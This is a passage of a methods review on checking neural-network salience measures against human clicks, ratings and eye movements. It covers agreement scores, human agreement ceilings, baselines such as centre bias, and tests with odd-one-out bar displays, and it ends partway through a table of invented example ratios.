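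Researchers who collect clicks do not have to decide in advance what counts as an object. But a click shows only the person's first choice, so a stable map needs many people. If 30 per cent of viewers click on a bird, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points with 100 people and about ±20 points with 20 people.

Clicks can also replace an eye tracker. In *BubbleView* (2017), people see a blurred picture and click to reveal small circles of it. The clicks show where people want more detail, so they are closer to gaze data than to judgements of what stood out.

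To make a meaning map, researchers cut a scene into overlapping circular patches, either 3 or 7 degrees of visual angle across (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees). People who cannot see the rest of the scene rate how informative or recognisable each patch is, and the researchers average the ratings and smooth them into a map. An early set of maps used 165 raters. This method takes much more work than collecting clicks, and it cannot measure salience in the sense of contrast with the surroundings, which the raters never see.

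Meaning maps offer a rival explanation of gaze. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which people viewed scenes for 12 seconds, expecting questions about their memory of the scene or its beauty. Meaning maps and contrast-based saliency maps both predicted where they looked, but meaning and contrast overlap, and after a statistical correction for the overlap, only meaning predicted gaze independently. The tasks may have favoured meaning, since viewers who expect a memory test have a reason to look at recognisable things. Even so, a network map might match human gaze because it follows recognisable content, regardless of contrast.

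Eye tracking records the order and duration of viewers' fixations without asking them for a conscious judgement, but it requires an eye tracker and usually a laboratory visit. *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks* gives several reasons why viewers may fixate on points that don't interest them. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, the eyes have physical limits and imprecise aim, and each fixation depends on the one before it.

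Gaze can also reflect importance more than contrast. In the 2025 study *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, people with no set task looked more often at objects critical to understanding a scene than at irrelevant objects, the most meaningful patch, or the areas ranked highest by two programs that predict salience or gaze. When people were searching for a particular object, they looked at it most.

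### Explicit judgements compared with gaze

Koehler, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *What do saliency models predict?*, used the same 800 photographs for several tasks, so differences between the tasks could not come from different pictures. One group of 100 observers clicked on the most salient spot, which their instructions described as "something that stands out or catches your eye". Other groups viewed each picture for two seconds in front of an eye tracker. One of these groups looked freely, another decided whether the most salient thing was on the left or the right, and a third searched for a named object.

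According to *Scanpath modeling and classification with hidden Markov models*, which reused the data, 158 people took part in the three eye-tracking tasks. Each trial began with a cross at the centre or 13 degrees to either side, so the starting position did not always favour the middle.

Koehler and colleagues compared the responses with three algorithms that compute salience from the image alone. For each picture, they counted the share of clicks or fixations that fell inside an algorithm's five most salient regions. They also measured the distance from the responses to the nearest region and scored the full saliency maps. Bylinskii (2014), in slides with the same title as the study, reports that the algorithms predicted clicks better than fixations on all three scores. The algorithms also predicted responses taken from other pictures better than they predicted random points. Some of their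 success must therefore have come from people's general habits, such as favouring the middle of any picture.

*Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks* found that algorithms predicted clicks slightly better than free viewing. It tested 12 algorithms on the same data using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an algorithm scores a point people chose higher than a comparison point. Chance is 0.5. When the comparison points came from anywhere in the picture, 9 of the 12 algorithms predicted clicks better, and the average AUC over all 12 was 0.762 for clicks and 0.753 for free viewing. When the comparison points came from where people had looked in other pictures, which removes the reward for favouring the middle, all 12 predicted clicks better, with averages of 0.667 for clicks and 0.637 for free viewing.

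Other people's gaze predicted the clicks better than any algorithm did. The AUC was 0.87 for the gaze of people deciding between left and right, 0.84 for free viewers and 0.81 for people searching for an object, compared with 0.782 for the best algorithm. Fixations are therefore a reasonable substitute when nobody has collected clicks, especially if the viewers were thinking about salience. Bylinskii's slides show that people's clicks varied more than their first two fixations and about as much as later ones. In cluttered pictures, people's fixations differed more and the algorithms did worse.

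Masciocchi, Mihalaş and colleagues (2009), in *Everyone knows what is interesting*, asked more than 1,000 people which points in a scene they found most interesting, and recorded the eye movements of a separate group who viewed scenes freely. The people choosing points largely agreed with one another. Their choices correlated with the other group's gaze, and both correlated with a saliency map computed from contrast alone. Using separate groups was a good decision because people doing both tasks might click on something only because they had just looked at it.

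Masciocchi and colleagues conclude that contrast influences even the conscious choice of what is interesting, but the correlations could also arise because interesting objects often contrast with their backgrounds. *The Contributions of Image Content and Behavioral Relevancy to Overt Attention* gives some support to this alternative. In that study, 35 people scanned each picture completely and then clicked on the five points they found most interesting. These points predicted other people's gaze much better than any simple visual feature or pair of features. The simple features were most closely tied to gaze at places people had marked as interesting.

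### The wording of the question and the choice of people

People make different comparisons depending on whether they are asked what "stands out" or what is "interesting", "important" or "informative". A bright plastic bag may stand out from the sand around it without interesting anyone. What interests people depends on their tastes and on what they already know. Things are important for a purpose, and if the question does not give one, people will supply their own. Asking what is "informative" could lead people to choose a sign with writing on it, even a small grey one.

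Comparing published studies does not isolate the effect of these words, because the procedures differ too. In *A consensus-based elastic matching algorithm for mapping recall fixations onto encoding fixations*, people saw a picture for half a second before it became blurred, and then clicked on what was important. They took 1.63 seconds on average. In the experiment with 35 participants, people chose interesting points on a clear picture with no time limit. Any difference between the two sets of clicks might come from the blur or the time as much as from the question. To isolate the wording, a researcher could randomly assign people to one of two questions about the same pictures, then check whether agreement is lower between people given different questions than between people given the same one.

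Koehler and colleagues used the same pictures for each task, which makes the effect of the task easier to see. The more free viewers agreed with each other about where to look in a picture, the more the left-or-right group tended to agree among themselves, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlations between object search and the other two tasks were only 0.28 and 0.29. Langlois and colleagues collected human data from six tasks, which can be used to check whether a network measure matches people in general or only people doing one task.

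Expertise changes what a person can notice. Almost anyone can say what stands out on a beach, but an untrained person cannot be expected to spot an unusual shadow in a medical scan. Researchers have used expert ratings of document topics for a similar reason. Experts' theories can also affect their answers.

People without special training also differ. De Haas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2019), in *Individual differences in visual salience vary along semantic dimensions*, found that some people look at certain kinds of things, such as faces, writing, food or something in motion, as much as two or three times more than others do. People already differed in this way in where they looked first. If half of a group looks mostly at faces and the other half mostly at text, the average map describes neither half, even if more people of the same kinds are added.

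### Two recent designs

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) used human ratings to test interpretations of brain activity. They separated the brain responses of four people viewing photographs into components, each with its own pattern of strong and weak responses across 1,000 images. The images with the strongest responses for a component suggested an interpretation of it, such as "motion" or "hand actions". Marvi and colleagues then recruited 125 people online, each of whom rated 250 randomly chosen images from the set on a single question, such as "To what extent is motion occurring in this image?", using a scale from 1 to 7.

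The raters judged only the images, so they had no reason to favour any particular interpretation. In the lateral visual pathway, which is involved in perceiving motion and social situations, the ratings correlated with the components' responses at 0.66 for motion, 0.45 for hand actions and 0.31 for whether the contents were within reach. The same procedure would work for components of an artificial network.

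The design also has limits. If the five questions went to equal numbers of people, each image received only about six ratings per question, so a low correlation could come from noisy ratings as well as from a wrong interpretation. Because each person answered one question, the data can rank images by how much motion they contain, but they are weaker for comparing motion with hands within one image. Some questions asked how "prominent" something was, while the question about reach asked about a physical property that need not stand out. For scenes, some of the ratings came from an earlier project in which two experts predicted how strongly each image would drive a scene-selective part of the brain, rather than judging salience.

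Colin and colleagues used clicks to test whether people understand features inside image networks. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, people saw a synthetic picture that strongly activates it and nine photographs with heat maps of where it was active. They then clicked where they thought the feature appeared in a new photograph.

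The score depends on p, the share of pixels in the new photograph's heat map that are no hotter than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for a pixel of average heat:

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If a feature is concentrated in one spot, most pixels are cooler than average, and m might be 0.7. A click with p = 0.85 then scores 0.75. For a more evenly spread feature with m = 0.5, the same percentile scores 0.85. The adjustment makes scores for concentrated and spread-out features more comparable. The median scores of six networks ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

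A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, is the score for clicking on a pixel of average heat. Random clicks would instead average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 only when m is 0.5 and falls to 0.4 when m is 0.7. People also don't click at random, since they favour objects and the middle of the picture. A stronger baseline would be the score of clicks that people made on the same photograph while looking for a different feature.

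The heat map is also a model-internal measure, made by covering random parts of the picture, so a low score could come from an error in the map. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with an unrelated attribution method, and the broad order of the networks stayed the same. The original question tests whether people can find a feature, and they may find one even if it doesn't stand out. To study salience, a researcher would instead ask people to click on what stands out and score the clicks against a network's salience map.

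### A short protocol

Researchers should ask the question in one sentence, define its main word and, if it asks what is important, say for what purpose. Each participant should answer only one version of the question. An example helps, but it should come from outside the test set and not teach participants to choose large or central objects. Researchers should randomize the order of the pictures and the side on which each item of a pair appears. Participants should not see the network's scores before judging.

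**Attention checks.** Colin and colleagues required people to pass at least four of six practice trials and all four catch trials, which check whether a person is paying attention. They also excluded anyone whose total time was more than three standard deviations from the average. Of about 440 people, 377 remained. The study paid $2.95 per person for 10 to 13 minutes, or about $1,300 in total before fees. A salience study needs catch trials with an obvious answer, such as one red disc among grey ones. It should not exclude people for disagreeing with the majority on the real pictures, because this would make people look more alike than they are.

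**Number of raters.** The right number depends on what the study needs to estimate. Colin and colleagues wanted one score per network, and their pilot study showed that testing more features helped more than collecting repeated judgements of each feature. A study that ranks the objects within a picture needs many judgements of every object. A pilot can show how many. If r is the average correlation between two single raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is approximately:

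reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, six raters give a reliability of 0.60 and twenty give 0.83.

**Split-half reliability.** The researcher divides the raters at random into two halves, averages the judgements within each half and correlates the two sets of averages. Repeating this with many random splits and averaging the correlations makes the result depend less on any one split. Each half contains only half the raters, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full group, which is approximately 2r / (1 + r). For example, a split-half correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of about 0.75. The researcher also uses such figures to calculate the human agreement ceiling. If the study compares rankings within pictures, the researcher should also calculate the split-half correlation within each picture. Pooling objects from all the pictures can make reliability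 look high because raters agree on which pictures are more striking, even if they disagree about what stands out in each one.

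## Scoring the agreement between two rankings

Suppose people rank six objects in a photograph from 1 to 6, and a model-internal measure ranks the same objects 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The measure swaps neighbours but never moves an object more than one place. Spearman's coefficient summarises the distances between the two sets of ranks. If d is the difference between an object's two ranks and n is the number of objects:

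ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Every d here is 1 or −1, so Σd² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of objects instead. Six objects form 15 pairs, and the two rankings put 12 of them in the same order and 3 in opposite orders:

τ = (same order − opposite order) / all pairs = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60

The two coefficients are on different scales, so a Spearman value from one study is not directly comparable with a Kendall value from another. Tau is easier to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is 80 per cent here. Spearman's coefficient uses squared rank differences, so a single badly misplaced object lowers it a lot. Both formulas assume that there are no ties. With ties, Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. For Kendall's, a version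 called tau-b adjusts the denominator.

Even a Spearman coefficient as high as 0.83 provides little evidence of agreement when only six objects are ranked. There are 720 ways to order them, and 21 of these give a coefficient of 0.83 or more, so the exact one-sided p-value is 21/720, or about 0.03. For Kendall's tau, 49 orderings give a value at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is about 0.07. The agreement is therefore significant at the usual 5 per cent level by Spearman's coefficient but not by Kendall's.

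A ranking of only four objects provides even less evidence of agreement. *Focus Where It Counts* illustrates its captioning system with a street scene in which a person ranked the crosswalk first, then the traffic light, the people and the bicycle. A standard model's caption mentioned the people first and the rest in the person's order, for a tau of 0.33. The salience-driven system mentioned all four in the person's order, for a tau of 1. But a random ordering of four objects would match perfectly one time in 24, and the developers chose this scene as an illustration.

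Averaging tau over more pictures reduces the noise. For random rankings of six objects, tau has a standard deviation of 0.35 for a single picture but only 0.035 when averaged over 100 pictures, so even an average tau of 0.10 would be hard to explain by chance.

### Overlap between the top items

Sometimes only the top of the ranking matters, for example when a caption has room for three objects. Top-k overlap is the share of people's top k items that are also in the measure's top k. A random ranking of n items would have an expected overlap of k/n.

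In the six-object example, the overlap is 0 when k = 1 (chance level 0.17), 1 when k = 2 (chance level 0.33) and 0.67 when k = 3 (chance level 0.50). A researcher who chose k after seeing these results could therefore report either complete failure or complete success. Chance also depends on the number of objects, so 60 per cent agreement on the top object is far above chance for pictures of ten objects (10 per cent) but only slightly above it for pictures of two (50 per cent).

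For regions of an image or words in a text, people often mark a set of any size. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare such a set, G, with the set S that a saliency method selects, using three scores:

IoU = size of overlap / size of G and S combined

ground truth coverage = size of overlap / size of G

saliency coverage = size of overlap / size of S

Suppose people mark 20 patches covering a fishing rod. If the network's map selects 10 of those patches and nothing else, saliency coverage is 1 and ground truth coverage is 0.5. If it selects all 20 and another 20 patches of the water behind the rod, the two values are reversed. Intersection over union (IoU) is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a map that is too narrow from one that is too wide.

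Most saliency methods give continuous scores, so someone has to choose a cut-off for S. For gradients, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels more than one standard deviation above the picture's average. A lower cut-off enlarges S, which never lowers ground truth coverage. Saliency coverage can also be high by chance. If the marked object fills 60 per cent of the picture, a random selection of pixels has an expected saliency coverage of 0.6.

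The scores also depend on what G represents. For everyday photographs, Boggust and colleagues used boxes drawn around the labelled object, which mark the object's location rather than what stands out to people. One picture of an electric locomotive scored low because the saliency method selected the tracks around it, although the network classified the picture correctly. A viewer might well find the tracks striking too, but a box around the locomotive would not show this.

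### Scores for maps of fixations

Eye-tracking researchers usually compare maps instead of lists, and four scores are common. In these scores, P is the network's map and Q is a map of where people looked, made by blurring the recorded fixations.

- **AUC**, defined in the previous section, depends only on the order of P's values, not on their size.
- **NSS** (normalised scanpath saliency) rescales P to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixated points. Chance is 0.
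- **Correlation** is the Pearson correlation between P and Q over all pixels.
- **KL divergence** treats both maps as probabilities and computes Σ Q × log(Q/P). Lower is better, and 0 means that the maps are identical.

The agreement measures can disagree even on a picture with four cells. Suppose the shares of fixations in the cells are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Map A predicts 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, and map B predicts 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

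| Score | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (ties count half) | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| NSS | 0.91 | 0.80 | A |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.87 | A |
| KL divergence | infinite | 0.35 | B |

Map A is closer to the human pattern in most respects, but it assigns zero probability to a cell where a tenth of the fixations fell, which makes its KL divergence infinite. Programs avoid infinite values by adding a small constant to the map, and the size of the constant can determine which map scores better. If a researcher adds 0.01 to every cell and rescales, the divergence is 0.16 for A and 0.35 for B, so A scores better on all four measures.

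The same conflict occurs with real data. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) used 300 photographs that 39 people had each viewed for two seconds. They tested how well one person's fixation map and a plain blob in the middle of the picture each predicted everybody else's fixations.

| Prediction | Correlation | NSS | AUC | KL divergence |
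|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's map | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
| Central blob | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 |

The person's map scores better on three measures but much worse on KL divergence. People make only four to six fixations in two seconds, so most of one person's map is close to zero. A map with the same value everywhere scored 2.09 on KL divergence, which is also better than the person's map.

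*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) notes that such scores often rank models differently, and that two leading benchmarks used different versions of AUC for their official rankings. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed that no single map would be best on every score, even if someone knew the exact probability of a fixation at every point. The probabilities themselves score best on NSS, whereas a blurred version scores best on correlation and KL divergence, because the human map is blurred. On shuffled AUC, which takes its comparison points from fixations on other pictures, the best map is the probabilities divided by people's general tendency to look at each place.

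Their solution is to have the model predict probabilities and then derive a different map from them for each score. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) similarly found that scores which gave conflicting results on raw maps largely agreed once the maps were converted into probabilities. This approach suits models that predict fixations, but a gradient map does not represent probabilities, and fitting a conversion would add another model between the network and the human data. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or correlation for maps that are not probabilities, which seems the sensible default for most model-internal measures.

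The choice of score does not always change the conclusion. Christian and colleagues repeated their comparison of four captioning networks with five other scores, and the networks' rankings were similar across scores, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.87. Reporting a second score of a different kind is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on the score.

### The human agreement ceiling

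A measure cannot match human judgements perfectly if people disagree with one another. The highest correlation it could achieve is still above the correlation between two people, which researchers often treat as the limit.

Suppose each person's scores consist of a signal s that everyone shares, plus noise that is independent for each person:

x₁ = s + e₁ and x₂ = s + e₂

Let S be the variance of the signal and E the variance of each person's noise. The two people have only the signal in common, so their covariance is S and their correlation is:

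r = S / (S + E)

A perfect measure of the shared signal would output s. Its covariance with the first person is also S, but it has no noise of its own, so its variance is S instead of S + E. Its correlation with that person is:

S / √(S × (S + E)) = √(S / (S + E)) = √r

If two people's rankings correlate at 0.25, a perfect measure's ranking would correlate with each of theirs at 0.5. The correlation is higher because only the person's ranking is noisy, whereas both rankings are noisy when two people are compared.

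A measure that reaches 100 per cent of human agreement, here a correlation of 0.25 with individuals, predicts one person's judgements as well as another person does. But its correlation with the shared signal is only 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so it accounts for a quarter of the signal's variance. A result above 100 per cent does not show that a network understands salience better than people do, because the average of several people's judgements would also exceed 100 per cent.

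Christian and colleagues used the average correlation between two participants as their upper bound, which was 0.272 for one task and 0.248 for the other. With the square roots of these values, 0.52 and 0.50, as the ceiling, their percentages would be roughly half as large. The exact figure depends on how agreement varies between pictures, because the correct ceiling for a score averaged over pictures is the average of the square roots. If r is 0.04 for half of the pictures and 0.50 for the rest, that average is 0.45, while the square root of the average r is 0.52.

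When the human data are group averages, the ceiling is the square root of their reliability. The split-half correlation of 0.6 in the previous section gave a reliability of 0.75, so the ceiling is 0.87. A measure that correlates with the group average at 0.60 reaches 69 per cent of that ceiling.

Other researchers use different denominators. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, one person's map correlated with the map of the remaining observers at 0.53. They also fitted a curve to the results for groups of 1 to 19 people and estimated from it that the maps of two unlimited groups would correlate at 1.00. A network with a correlation of 0.50 would reach 94 per cent of the first figure and 50 per cent of the second. The second figure is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.18, although no correlation can exceed 1. A percentage means little unless the study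 defines 100 per cent and reports the raw correlation.

The derivation treats differences between people as noise, but some are stable preferences, such as looking at faces or at text. A single map for everybody still cannot score above √r on average in a large group, although separate maps for different kinds of viewers could. For Spearman's coefficient, √r is an upper limit that even the best ranking may not quite reach. The formula does not apply to Kendall's tau, but researchers can estimate its ceiling by simulation.

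### Baselines that a measure must beat

The shared signal includes habits that don't depend on the particular picture. The best known is centre bias. People tend to look at the middle, and photographers tend to put their subject there, which is why the central blob above had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for a real person.

Christian and colleagues built a stronger version of this baseline. For each picture, they averaged all participants' fixation maps from the other 199 pictures into a centre map. They then calculated how well several simple maps correlated with individual gaze, before and after statistically correcting for the centre map. The social task was about what a person in the picture was paying attention to.

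| Map | Social | Social, corrected | Description | Description, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 0.203 | −0.005 | 0.233 | −0.005 |
| GBVS | 0.206 | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.042 |
| Spectral residual | 0.186 | 0.144 | 0.191 | 0.146 |
| Edges | 0.183 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.134 |
| Outlines of people | 0.266 | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.147 |

GBVS (graph-based visual saliency) marks places that differ from the rest of the picture, and spectral residual marks departures from the patterns typical of photographs. GBVS looks slightly better until the correction, after which spectral residual is about three times as high. The reason is that GBVS maps correlated with the centre map at 0.93. The correction is a partial correlation:

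partial r = (r_mh − r_mc × r_hc) / √((1 − r_mc²) × (1 − r_hc²))

Here m is the measure, h is human gaze and c is the centre map. For GBVS in the social task, the numerator is 0.206 − 0.93 × 0.203 = 0.017 and the denominator is 0.36, which gives the 0.048 in the table.

Correcting for centre bias can also remove too much. If the most striking object really is in the middle, partial correlation and shuffled AUC both give a measure too little credit for finding it. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that centre bias is part of how people view pictures, so ignoring it entirely may be wrong when the goal is to predict gaze. For validating a measure of salience, it makes sense to report scores with and without the correction and to include pictures whose main objects are off-centre.

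In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) use a score that subtracts the result of always looking at the centre. EVA is a classifier that examines a picture through a series of small glimpses, which they compared with human fixations. Without its convolutional feature extractor, EVA did better on NSS (0.511 against 0.481), AUC (0.703 against 0.692) and two scores that compare sequences of fixations. The full version did better on the centre-corrected score (0.064 against 0.057). That score also rewards human-like movement, so the centre correction may not explain the reversal. The differences are also small, and Pan and colleagues report no margins of error for them.

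Like centre bias, simple contrast is a shortcut. The edge map in the table takes almost no computation, but it matched gaze better than one of the four trained captioning networks in both tasks. Outlines of people, drawn by human annotators, beat all four networks in the social task, so a network that only found people would have looked very human. For rankings of whole objects, size is another shortcut.

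News articles put the main facts first, so a measure that favours early words may agree with readers for that reason alone. People also rarely mark words such as "the" and "of", which are short and common. Suppose a ten-word sentence has five such words, and people rank all five below the other words. A measure that separates the two groups but orders the words within each group at random gets all 25 pairs between the groups right. Agreements and disagreements among the other 20 pairs cancel out on average, so the measure's expected tau is 25/45, or about 0.56, which a list of word frequencies could match without any neural network.

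A researcher can guard against this by predicting human scores from position, frequency and length on one set of texts, then testing on other texts whether adding the network's measure improves the predictions. A simpler check is to calculate tau only among the less common words.

The last baseline is the same network with random weights. Its architecture and the picture still shape the maps of this untrained network, as they did in the guided backpropagation maps that reproduced the photograph. If the trained network's maps match human judgements no better than those of several randomly initialised copies, training did not produce the agreement. The comparison also gives evidence about whether a measure is faithful to the network.

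### Inflation through tuning

Testing many settings and reporting only the best can make chance agreement look real. Suppose 144 attention heads have no relation to human judgements, and each is tested on 25 pictures, each showing six objects. Each head's average tau would have a standard deviation of 0.07 around zero. If the heads were independent, the best would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, a tau of roughly 0.19. With 200 pictures, the best head's expected tau would fall to about 0.07.

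Choosing among layers or blur widths inflates scores in the same way. Held-out selection prevents this. The researcher splits the pictures into, say, five parts and uses four of them to make every choice, including the layer, the head, the blur and the rule for pooling pixels into objects. The chosen setting is then scored on the fifth part. The researcher repeats this with each part as the test set and averages the five scores. Texts need to be split by document, because sentences from the same article share topics and words.

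Christian and colleagues chose heads this way for their networks with transformer decoders, which had 32 heads each. The same head scored best in all five rounds for both networks and both tasks. The researchers estimated that choosing and scoring on the same pictures would have raised the correlations by no more than 0.003. Tuning mattered little here because there were 200 pictures and the best head stood out. For Molmo, a larger model with 784 heads, the same head scored best in only three of the five rounds in the social task, where the top two heads were almost tied.

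Blurring a network's map can raise its score, even when the blur width is chosen fairly, because human fixation maps are smooth and blurring makes the network's map smooth too. With widths chosen on held-out pictures, blurring raised the scores of the four captioning networks by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human upper bound but did not change their order. In the main comparison, however, the simple contrast maps had their best blur and the captioning networks had none, which favoured the contrast maps. A fair comparison allows the same tuning for every measure, including the baselines.

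The benchmark that Bylinskii and colleagues describe provides a second collection of 1,003 pictures, with eye movements recorded using the same setup. Developers can adjust blur and centre bias on these pictures before testing on the other 300.

### Images and raters as the sampled units

Neighbouring pixels in a salience map are nearly identical, so they are not independent observations. The maps of Christian and colleagues, for example, were enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels from a grid of only 196 cells. If a researcher treated all 65,536 pixels as independent, a correlation of 0.02 would appear highly significant. Enlarging the maps further would make the p-value smaller without adding any information.

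Researchers usually want to know whether a result would hold for other pictures and other people, so pictures and people are the units of analysis. Christian and colleagues computed one correlation for each participant and picture. To compare two networks, they averaged over participants, which left 200 differences, one per picture. They randomly flipped the signs of these differences 10,000 times and checked how often the resulting average was as large as the observed one. If the networks were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped averages show what chance can produce.

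They also fitted a statistical model to 38,956 correlations, with terms for each participant and for each combination of participant and picture. The model had no term for each combination of network and picture, though a network may agree better with participants in general on some pictures than on others. Because the participants all saw the same pictures, this omission probably made the results look more certain than they were, so the test over pictures is more convincing.

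Recruiting more people does not make up for having few pictures. The variance of an average score is approximately:

variance between pictures / number of pictures + variance between people / number of people + remaining variance / number of judgements

If a measure's agreement with people has a standard deviation of 0.2 between pictures, the average over 25 pictures has a standard error of at least 0.04, even with a thousand raters. With 400 pictures, the error due to the choice of pictures falls to 0.01. To account for variation in both pictures and people, a researcher can repeatedly resample both from the data, with replacement, and recalculate everything each time, including the human agreement ceiling.

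## Testing with displays whose salience is known from perception research

People disagree about what stands out in most photographs, which keeps the human agreement ceiling low, but they disagree much less about a grid of upright bars with one tilted bar. Psychologists have studied such displays for decades, so a researcher who uses them knows in advance which item should score highest. The researcher can also make that item stand out more or less by changing its tilt.

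### Contrast, pop-out and asymmetry

A vertical bar stands out among horizontal bars but not among other vertical ones, because its salience comes from contrast with the items around it, not from the strength of its own features. An odd item is also harder to find when the other items differ from one another.

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target as quickly as they can while the researcher varies the number of other items, called distractors. A red T among black Ts takes about the same time to find however many black Ts there are, an effect called pop-out. But if the distractors are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each extra item adds time. Psychologists call this a conjunction search. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, reanalysed a public set of human trials and found that each item added 9.2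 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 milliseconds when it was absent. Confirming an absence takes longer because people have to check more of the display.

The two kinds of search lie on a continuum. As a target becomes more different from its distractors, people find it more efficiently, until it pops out. A validation can therefore test whether measured salience increases with that difference, as it should, which is more demanding than testing only whether the odd item ranks first.

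Swapping the target and the distractors can also change how hard the search is. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical bars, but take longer to find a vertical bar among tilted ones. A common explanation is that the visual system registers tilt as a feature that vertical bars lack, so only the tilted target has a feature that its distractors don't. The angle between target and distractors is the same in both displays, so a measure based only on that angle would miss this asymmetry.

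### The Itti-Koch model

The contrast-based method of Itti, Koch and Niebur, published in 1998, turns these ideas into a calculation:

1. **Feature maps.** The program makes maps of brightness, of two colour contrasts (red against green and blue against yellow) and of four orientations, each at several scales from fine to coarse.
2. **Centre-surround differences.** It subtracts a coarse version of each map from a finer one. A coarse pixel averages over a neighbourhood, so the difference is large only where a place differs from its surroundings. Using six pairs of scales gives 42 maps.
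3. **Normalisation.** It rescales every map to the same range, finds the highest peak M and the average m of the other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)².
4. **Summation.** It adds up the maps for brightness, colour and orientation separately, normalises the three results and averages them into one saliency map.
5. **Winner-take-all.** Simulated neurons compete until only the one at the highest point of the map is active, and attention goes there. The program then suppresses that location so that the next-highest point can win.

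Normalisation makes one odd bar score higher than 48 ordinary ones. Every bar differs from the blank background, so without this step the upright bars would score about as high as the tilted one. Suppose the maps run from 0 to 10. The map for tilted lines has one peak of 10, and its other peaks average 1, so the program multiplies the map by 81. The map for upright lines has 48 peaks close to 10, so the program multiplies it by a number close to 0.

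The same arithmetic makes one upright bar among 48 bars tilted at 45 degrees stand out just as strongly. Nothing in these steps favours tilted bars, so the model does not explain the human asymmetry.

### The V1 saliency hypothesis

In the late 1990s, the neuroscientist Li Zhaoping proposed that the brain computes its saliency map in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes enter the cortex. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the scene, and many respond most strongly to a particular orientation or colour. Nearby neurons that respond to similar features tend to suppress each other. When one tilted bar appears among upright bars, the neurons responding to the upright bars suppress one another, so the neuron responding to the tilted bar becomes the most active. Under this hypothesis, the salience of a location is the response of its most active neuron, and the superior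 colliculus, a midbrain structure, uses these responses to direct the eyes.

Measuring a location's salience by its most active neuron gives different predictions from adding up responses across features, as the Itti-Koch model does. People immediately see the border between a patch of left-tilted bars and a patch of right-tilted bars, because bars at the border have fewer similar neighbours and receive less suppression. The border becomes much harder to see when a pattern of horizontal and vertical bars is added across the whole picture. These bars produce strong responses everywhere, so the maximum response at the border no longer stands out. If the brain added the responses, the border would still have a higher total than its surroundings.

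A more surprising experiment uses equipment like 3D film glasses to show the left eye an array of Xs with one O, and the right eye a single X. People see one combined array in which the right-eye X looks like all the others. While searching for the O, they often look at that X first, even when they cannot tell whether the array contains an item shown to the other eye. V1 is the only visual area of the cortex with neurons tuned to which eye a signal came from, so this result strongly supports a role for V1. It also shows that an item can attract people's gaze even if they don't judge that it stands out.

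Many researchers have instead placed the control of attention in frontal and parietal areas, and some recordings conflict with the V1 hypothesis. In *A Simple Computational Model of Salience Map Formation in the Brain*, Leite argues that the superior colliculus computes attention, using information from several levels of the visual pathway that recognises objects. One reason is that text and faces attract attention, as edges do. A V1 neuron responds to too small a patch of the image to detect a face. However, the V1 hypothesis covers only stimulus-driven attention, so the dispute matters more for photographs of people than for grids of bars. A test of a network needs only the behavioural fact that people find the tilted bar quickly, whichever brain area is responsible.

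### A test with tilted bars

To test a model-internal measure, a researcher can draw a 7 by 7 grid with 48 upright bars and one bar tilted by an angle between, say, 5 and 90 degrees. The tilted bar should appear equally often in every position, and small random shifts in the bars' positions prevent the grid from forming accidental patterns. The researcher then runs the network, applies the measure and calculates:

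ratio = highest score on the target / highest score on any distractor

A ratio of 1 means that the tilted bar has no advantage over the strongest upright one. Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues (2020), in *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?*, used this ratio for photographs and another score for artificial displays:

global saliency index = (T − D) / (T + D)

T is the average score on the target and D is the average on the distractors. The index runs from −1 to 1. The index and the ratio can disagree. If the target scores 6 throughout and the distractors average 2, but one distractor reaches 8, the index is 0.5 while the ratio is only 0.75, and a program that selects the most salient item would choose the wrong bar. Neither formula works with negative scores, so a gradient measure needs absolute values.

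People should search the same displays so that the researcher can compare their search times with the ratio at each angle. The invented ratios below show three possible outcomes.

| Measure | 5° | 15° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

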